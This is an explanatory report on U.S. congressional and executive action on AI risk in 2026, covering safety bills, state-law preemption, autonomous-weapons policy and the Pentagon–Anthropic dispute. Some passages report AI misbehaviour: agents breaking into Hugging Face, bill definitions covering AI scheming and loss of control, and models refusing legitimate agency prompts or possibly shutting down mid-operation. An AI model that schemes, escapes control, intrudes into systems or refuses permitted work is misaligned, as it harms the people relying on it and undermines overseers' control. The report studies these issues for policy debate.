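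The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to come from a model that helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or acts on its own without meaningful human oversight. Because the definition covers both a disaster that kills 60 people and one that kills everybody, a member who doesn't believe AI could cause extinction can still vote for rules that would make it less likely.

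Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, defines "adverse AI incidents" to include loss of control, foreign weaponization, scheming by an AI system, and serious erosion of civil liberties or markets. The testing program would last seven years, and the energy secretary would have to send Congress a recommendation for a permanent system within 360 days, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

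Klobuchar and Cruz began with the narrower danger that someone might use AI to get a biological or nuclear weapon. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to send in government auditors, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took part in the talks and said Congress could do this without "harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

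On September 10, Semafor reporter Ashley Gold wrote that the senators might introduce the bill within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold described disputes over how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

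Some sponsors emphasize the AI race in a bill's title and address AI's dangers in its provisions. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, has a short title that begins "Preserving American Dominance". The full title of Sen. Blackburn's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* has initials that spell TRUMP AMERICA AI, and it also refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". That bill's first provision after the definitions would impose a duty of care on companies that make chatbots.

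### Should federal law override the states?

Blackburn's "interstate chaos" refers to state AI laws. Politicians have used the race with China most directly against regulation when arguing for preemption, which would override those laws. They argue that fifty sets of rules slow American developers while Chinese developers answer to a single government. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a mild version of this argument in May 2026, warning that a "patchwork" of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness.

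In 2025 Cruz and his allies tried to attach preemption of state AI rules to the Republican budget law. The Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The opposition was less firm than that margin suggests. Thierer told Roll Call that the main complaint was "you can't preempt something with nothing", since Congress would have blocked state rules without writing any of its own (*What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026). At a House hearing that September, he offered narrower options, including overriding only state rules on frontier models, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). Cruz's side tried again with the annual defense bill and failed.

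Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from them. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that only Congress can preempt state law, though lawsuits and lost grants can pressure a state. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for listing the state laws it considered burdensome.

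The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 answered Thierer's complaint by proposing a trade. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the change would affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

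Narrowing the proposal made the argument about the race with China more plausible, but it also brought the race into direct conflict with safety. A state law on hiring software or deepfakes can hardly slow the training of a new model, so the race is a poor reason to override it. State laws on how companies build models might slow those companies a little, but these are also the laws that legislators wrote to prevent catastrophe. Whether the public would lose protection if they were overridden depends on how strong the federal replacement is.

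Members now disagree over whether states should be able to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Lieu accepts that Congress may set a national standard but would reject one that prevents stricter state rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

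### What the White House did instead

In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, the administration briefly considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. This would have been stricter than most of these bills. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

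The administration took a weaker approach. Executive Order 14409 includes measures on national security risks but rules out mandatory licensing of new models. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the security review that Trump set up by order in June is voluntary and lets developers share models with the government before release.

The accord that Trump signed with company heads in September is voluntary too. The signers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord did not rule out later regulation.

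The accord's safety audits resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the accord, unlike a law, can't fine a company that refuses one. Sanders's office had already collected earlier promises of this kind. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office said in September that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. The companies could reply that the conditions for stopping had not arisen, though they wrote those conditions and also decide when they have been met.

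### Why so little passed

The short calendar is part of the explanation. The Senate had about three weeks in session between Coxon's warning and the midterm elections, and the House had less. Johnson let the recess go ahead even though 107 Democrats asked him to cancel it and hold votes on AI safeguards. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote on September 16 in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the elections was "essentially shut". But the short calendar does not explain why the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had already been in committee for almost a year.

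The Senate sent that bill and the superintelligence ban to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz, as chairman, decides which bills get a markup. In the House, the Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that up to eight committees could have claimed it, so its authors split it into 11 bills. The ones that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. A select committee on AI would reduce the number of committees involved, but Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

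Both parties are divided. DeSantis fought Trump's order on state laws, and Hawley wants mandatory testing that Trump opposes. Among Democrats, Sanders wants to stop development, while Trahan and Lieu want rules for companies that continue it. Preemption of state laws makes a deal harder. The industry and many Republicans would accept some federal rules in exchange for an end to state ones, but many Democrats fear that this would leave only weak federal rules.

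On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and suggested that existing law was enough. Republican leaders have little reason to spend floor time and divide their party over a bill he probably won't sign. In those same months, Congress passed the permitting law, and leaders agreed to put chip export bills in the defense bill. The race frame helped both efforts, but so did long-running negotiations, and the chip bills had the added advantage of going into a bill that Congress passes every year.

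### What Democrats plan for 2027

Every bill in the table will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats will have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

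The moderate bills have a better chance with those numbers. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking leadership post in November, said the Kill Switch Act could pass even before January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

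Others want to go further. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

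The party's leaders have promised less. A spokeswoman for Schumer said that he and the incoming committee heads would have "an ambitious AI agenda" ready in January that would address serious risks while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a select committee. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the leadership vote to Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a position. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

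Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, said he hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Moran is one of three chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats match their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education. Doing so might get a bill signed, but none of those subjects involves losing control of AI.

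Democrats can also investigate the companies without Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote on election night that somebody would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

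## What do lawmakers say for and against autonomous weapons?

Congress has never banned weapons that choose their own targets. The main American rule on them is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. Senators took a new interest in it in 2026, after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and President Trump ordered the directive rewritten within 90 days.

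### What the directive requires

The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human does not have to approve each shot, though people often read the requirement that way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a commander who studies a stretch of desert, concludes that only enemy tanks are moving there, and launches a drone to find and destroy them has exercised judgment, even though the drone picks the tanks.

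The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does.

| Pentagon category | Common name | What the human does | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target or the specific group of targets | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches, and can halt an attack | Needed, except for defending bases, vehicles and ships against missiles and other equipment |
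| Autonomous | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then need not act | Needed, except for non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment |

When the directive requires approval, three senior officials must approve the weapon before development starts, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this for "urgent military need". Developers also have to test a weapon against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if its software changes how it operates. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for more input.

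The directive does not define how much judgment is "appropriate". In 2018 the US government called it "a flexible term" because the right amount differs between weapons and kinds of warfare. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as vague as before. A change would have mattered because the phrase is central to the American position in United Nations talks on these weapons, according to CNAS (2023), a defense think tank. One argument for flexibility is that a crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to act, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days. But it leaves members of Congress without a fixed standard for checking whether a particular weapon complies. The Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).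 Congress has since required yearly reports.

The directive excludes mines and cyberweapons, and it binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, the police or border agents, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. It also doesn't cover software that finds targets but isn't itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

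Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told a reporter that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service had told members of Congress that the directive does not require this, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A lawmaker who trusts the official would wrongly think the directive already forbids weapons that operate without a human in the loop.

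Trump gave the order in a June 5 memorandum, which told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly and to review the directive every year. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December.

### If rivals will build them anyway

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expects any policy on military AI to be out of date within six months. He told NOTUS that "you have to include in that discussion what the adversaries are doing", because American forces will have to respond to it. Pentagon officials have similarly said that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Ted Cruz said more bluntly that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones.

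The strength of this argument depends on what competitors are building, which is the first thing the Congressional Research Service suggests members of Congress find out. It also asks whether the United States is investing enough in ways to defeat such weapons. A rival's drone swarm is a reason to build a defense against swarms, which may or may not be another swarm, but the best defense may itself have to pick targets without waiting for a person.

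Opponents worry that the weapons will spread. The directive allows sales abroad under the ordinary export rules, and Human Rights Watch warns that the United States would lose exclusive control over any weapons that left the country. Supporters can reply that other countries will sell them if Washington doesn't. That is plausible for cheap drones, which need few rare parts, but if so, an American lead in them would not last long.

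### Speed, jamming and cheap drones

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would supply robotic weapons to the whole military. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He added that the country needed "both quality and quantity".

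The argument from speed is strongest in defense. If a ship faces dozens of missiles at once, its crew cannot approve each interception in time, and the directive already exempts such defenses from senior review as long as an operator supervises them. But these defenses can also hit the wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American one for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Crews were supervising the batteries, but a person with seconds to decide tends to accept the machine's identification. Speed is a much weaker reason for letting a machine choose a building as a target, because a building does not move and a person has time to decide.

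Supporters also say that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and that a drone that finds its own targets can keep operating. The Congressional Research Service has told members that operating without reliable communications is the main military reason for such weapons. But without the link, the operator can't call the drone back either. Under the directive, a weapon that can't stay within its limits must break off or signal for help, and with the link down it can only break off. The safeguard therefore depends on the weapon detecting that something has gone wrong, which may be harder than finding a target.

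The evidence for cheap drones comes from Ukraine, where by one estimate drones have caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties. That figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers by video all the way to the target, so it supports buying many more drones but doesn't show that they should be autonomous. The argument for autonomy is that an army cannot train a pilot for every drone if it plans to launch tens of thousands.

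### Do machines make fewer mistakes?

The US government told other countries in 2018 that automated targeting could strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If so, refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths. Opponents answer that software misidentifies people and buildings in ways a soldier would not.

This argument gained a terrible example in 2026, when a missile hit a girls' school near a military base in the first days of the American war with Iran and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The site had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until 2016 at the latest. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports speculation that Anthropic's model, Claude, had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker instead blamed old information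 in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and the officials behind it. He wrote that people had built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

The strike is weak evidence against autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. If the Pentagon is right that people make its critical decisions, people approved this strike and missed the error. That should worry both sides, because opponents usually ask for human approval, which did not prevent the error, and supporters promise accuracy, which software cannot deliver from a bad database. Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. At that rate, one reviewer working around the clock would have less than a minute and a half per attack, and ten would have less than 15 minutes.

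Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, is less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a drone that might attack their own troops, but their incentive to avoid hitting the wrong people on the other side is weaker and depends more on law and discipline.

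### Safer soldiers, easier wars

Drones don't put a crew at risk, and few lawmakers of either party would dismiss that advantage. But Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it "easier to kill people, which means it's easier for you to go to war".

Gallego's point is probably also true of bombers, cruise missiles and the remotely piloted drones that the United States has used for more than twenty years, so it isn't an argument against autonomy in particular. Autonomy would make a difference if it let a government fight on a scale for which it now lacks the people, or if two sides' machines reacted to each other before either government could step in. Gallego offered no evidence that either has happened, and evidence would be hard to find before such a war.

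His other objections are about American forces. In a letter to Hegseth about the ordered rewrite, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do about the risks to troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders' judgment. He set a June 26 deadline for answers to six questions. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Another was whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). These questions are harder for supporters to dismiss than the general warning about war because they appeal to the supporters' own goal of military strength.

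### Who answers for a mistake?

"Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," said Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the AI provisions in the Senate's defense bill. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took a similar position in 2017, when he testified to Congress against letting robots decide whether to take a human life, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress signals where the next U.S. wars will be won*.

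Statistics about accuracy cannot answer this objection, because someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill will still believe it if the machine makes half as many mistakes. But the objection is hard to apply consistently, because soldiers have long used weapons that kill without anyone deciding to kill at that moment. The clearest example is the land mine, which the directive does not cover.

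Accountability is a more practical concern. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, wants the law to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and the Senate Armed Services Committee added his provision to its defense bill. The Pentagon replies that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully already rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

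Both may be right, since naming a responsible person is easier than holding that person to account. If a commander follows every rule and launches a properly tested weapon that destroys a bus, the commander is formally responsible. But war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, and the commander showed neither, while the engineers were far away and meant no harm. The same gap in accountability exists when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but it would become more serious if autonomous weapons failed more often or in ways no commander could have foreseen.

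According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), Trump's June memorandum makes commanders personally accountable for keeping AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorized surveillance.

### A model that refuses to fire

Gillibrand fears a machine without a conscience, while Representative John McGuire worried at the April 2026 House roundtable that a model's moral scruples might stop American forces from taking lethal action.

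The worry is reasonable, since developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, and a model can refuse too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude would not answer some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Declining to answer a health agency's prompts is very different from a weapon that will not fire, and nobody has publicly reported a model refusing a strike.

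It is also unclear whether McGuire would object to every refusal. American soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and a machine that always obeys would remove that check. The directive also requires a kind of refusal, because weapons must break off attacks outside their limits. But commanders set those limits. McGuire's complaint makes most sense as an objection to limits set by a private company, and by the time he spoke the Pentagon was already fighting a company over such limits.

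### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include a clause allowing "any lawful use" in all its contracts for AI services.

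Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run them. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

Hegseth answered that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, decide how the military fights. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because nobody would want to wait for the company's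 approval during a battle.

The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that no American law bans autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have limited the military mainly to the general laws of war. Anthropic's position would let each supplier set its own limits, so the rules for American weapons would depend on which company wins the contract, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Both problems come from the lack of a law, which only Congress can pass.

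At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems, so the two threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, accusing the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

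The matter reached Congress partly because the law requires the Pentagon to explain such a designation to the relevant committees. The law allows the designation only when milder measures are not reasonably available, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any he had considered. Some lawmakers called for a settlement and for Congress to set rules itself. The Congressional Research Service told members in April that the military was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside autonomous weapons. The two sides had been fighting over permission for future use. The service suggested that Congress could write the directive into law, require more notification, or restrict funding for particular uses.

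Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted in her order that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. She also noted that Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here," the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban.

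On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. McGuire has a similar fear. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

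The majority's fear rested on modest evidence, including Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved such problems. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate models already in use. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could build restrictions into later versions. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could be a risk, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

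For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

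Trump's June memorandum is meant to prevent a repeat by requiring contracts that bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts can probably stop a company from switching off a system, but they will do less about a refusal that nobody noticed during training, the case McGuire described.

### Extinction or the laws of war?

The lawmakers who object to autonomous weapons mostly don't cite extinction. Gallego worries about friendly fire, allies and the ease of going to war. Gillibrand cites conscience and Kelly responsibility. Their reasons resemble those of the roughly 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that want a ban. The Congressional Research Service summarizes those groups' concerns as the risk of malfunction, accountability, and compliance with two rules of war, which require telling soldiers from civilians and keeping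 civilian harm in proportion to the military gain.

The same lawmakers also pay attention to larger dangers. Gallego proposed a select committee on AI in September, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's warning. At the April roundtable, Representative Yassamin Ansari, the Arizona Democrat who wants a ban on superintelligence, raised the use of AI in the Iran war as a separate matter. The dangers differ because a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank can kill everyone on the bus, but it does not make plans and cannot build a better drone.

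Members could connect autonomous weapons to existential risk, since behavior like that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be far more dangerous in a system that controlled weapons. The Democratic senators who wrote to Trump before the September summit came close to making this connection when they listed human control over autonomous systems alongside the monitoring of models. The connection is closest for nuclear weapons. The Senate's defense bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to launch one. The usual objection about accountability matters little in that case, because a launch might leave few people alive to hold anyone accountable.

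## What rules on military AI has Congress written?

Congress puts most of its rules on military AI into the NDAA, one of the few large bills it passes every year. Until 2026, those rules mostly required the Pentagon to provide information and plans. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) describes a provision in the fiscal 2025 bill requiring yearly updates on which lethal autonomous weapons the military had approved and deployed. The fiscal 2026 law created an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will write Pentagon policy on the risks of advanced AI and artificial general intelligence, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That may be the closest Congress has come to putting the existential-risk frame into law, though the officials can decide which risks to focus on.

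In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that would limit what the military may do with autonomous weapons and AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the limits as a first for the committee. The draft grew out of several bills that Democrats introduced while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court.

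### The competing bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2 that would forbid the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. Senator Mark Kelly, working with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, followed with another on June 4. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for using AI, and to design and use its autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

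Kelly's phrase differs from the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because people exercise judgment before an attack and mostly bear responsibility after it. A commander who launches a hundred drones can be responsible for everything they hit without having thought about any single target. Kelly's requirement therefore makes it easier to identify who is responsible for a mistake, but it would not by itself make anyone look at a target before an attack.

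Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wanted the Pentagon to name the people accountable for each system. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". This addition matters because the directive exempts such weapons from senior review on the grounds that a person picks the target. But if software drew up and ranked the list of targets, the person may be choosing from a list that is already wrong. Critics of the strike on the Iranian girls' school blamed roughly this kind of error. Schiff's bill would cover such software only if it is part of a weapon system, and the Pentagon could argue that a targeting database is not.

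Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, also had a proposal. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget, introduced the most influential bill on June 8. Two days later, the Armed Services Committee finished a draft that largely followed their text and took substantial portions from Kelly and Subramanyam's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

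Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 16 with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and the Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The bipartisan bill came late, six weeks after the House Armed Services Committee finished its NDAA.

| | Coons–Reed bill | Senate committee's draft | Other proposals |
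|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", sorted by how dangerous a failure would be | The same phrase, plus Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility" | Schiff: accountable individuals for each system. Beyer and Barrett: "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch one | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | Gillibrand: AI may not help target one either |
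| Surveillance in the United States | No monitoring or profiling without a warrant, unless other law allows it | A similar ban | More specific protections in other Democratic senators' bills |
| Targets | The weapon keeps to its intended time and area, or breaks off or asks for input | Also keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of target | Schiff: covers AI that recommends or ranks targets |

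None of the texts in the first two columns requires a person to approve each shot, so Bloomberg Law's headline about a ban on killer robots is too strong. The committee's draft would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the strength of the ban depends on what those words mean.

### What counts as appropriate?

The directive does not define "appropriate" human judgment. Coons and Reed tried to define it in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that divides appropriate human judgment into two levels. A weapon belongs in Level 1 if its failure would pose "little to no risk to human life or safety", and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high.

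These levels describe how bad a failure would be, but don't specify what a person has to do about it. A drone that jams radios might qualify for Level 1, and almost anything carrying explosives would be Level 2. The bill sets no stricter rules for Level 2 weapons than for Level 1 weapons. For AI that is not a weapon, it requires a privacy assessment only at Level 2.

Before a weapon enters prototyping or formal development, the review process would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify that its design lets commanders exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it. The under secretary would have to verify these points again before the military fields the weapon, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each verification would be valid for three years. Weapons that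 passed the Pentagon's earlier reviews, or were exempt from them, would have to go through the new one.

The bill is stricter than the directive in some ways and looser in others. The directive requires three senior officials to approve at each stage, while the bill requires one. In cases of urgent military need, the directive lets the deputy secretary waive all of the senior review except its legal part. The bill would let the under secretary temporarily waive only an updated legal review. The larger difference is that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive but could not rewrite a law. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive five days before the committee approved its draft.

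### A drone that nobody can call back

The Coons–Reed bill lists ten exceptions. Most resemble those in the directive, such as mines, cyber tools that do not kill, and supervised defenses against incoming missiles. The tenth is new and covers the kind of weapon that worries opponents most.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that goes on hunting tanks after the enemy has jammed its radio link. The bill requires personnel to "consistently monitor" the autonomous weapons they deploy, and nobody can monitor this drone once the link is gone. To use it anyway, the secretary of defense would have to go through these steps:

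1. Complete the review that other autonomous weapons go through.
2. Determine that the drone is "safer and more reliable" for the job than verified weapons that a person supervises continuously.
3. Notify the four congressional committees that handle defense policy and defense spending.
4. Wait 30 days. If any one of the four objects, the exception does not apply.

Jamming makes it easy to show that an autonomous drone is "more reliable," because a supervised drone is useless once it loses its link. Showing that the autonomous drone is "safer" should be harder, because a drone that can't operate doesn't hit civilians. How strict the test is would depend on whose safety the secretary counts, which the bill does not specify.

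After the 30 days, the bill's oversight policy and its review and monitoring requirements no longer cover the drone. The testing rules seem not to apply either, because they cover only systems under the policy. The bans on nuclear launch decisions and on force without appropriate judgment would still apply, but the bill defines appropriate judgment in the part from which the drone is now exempt.

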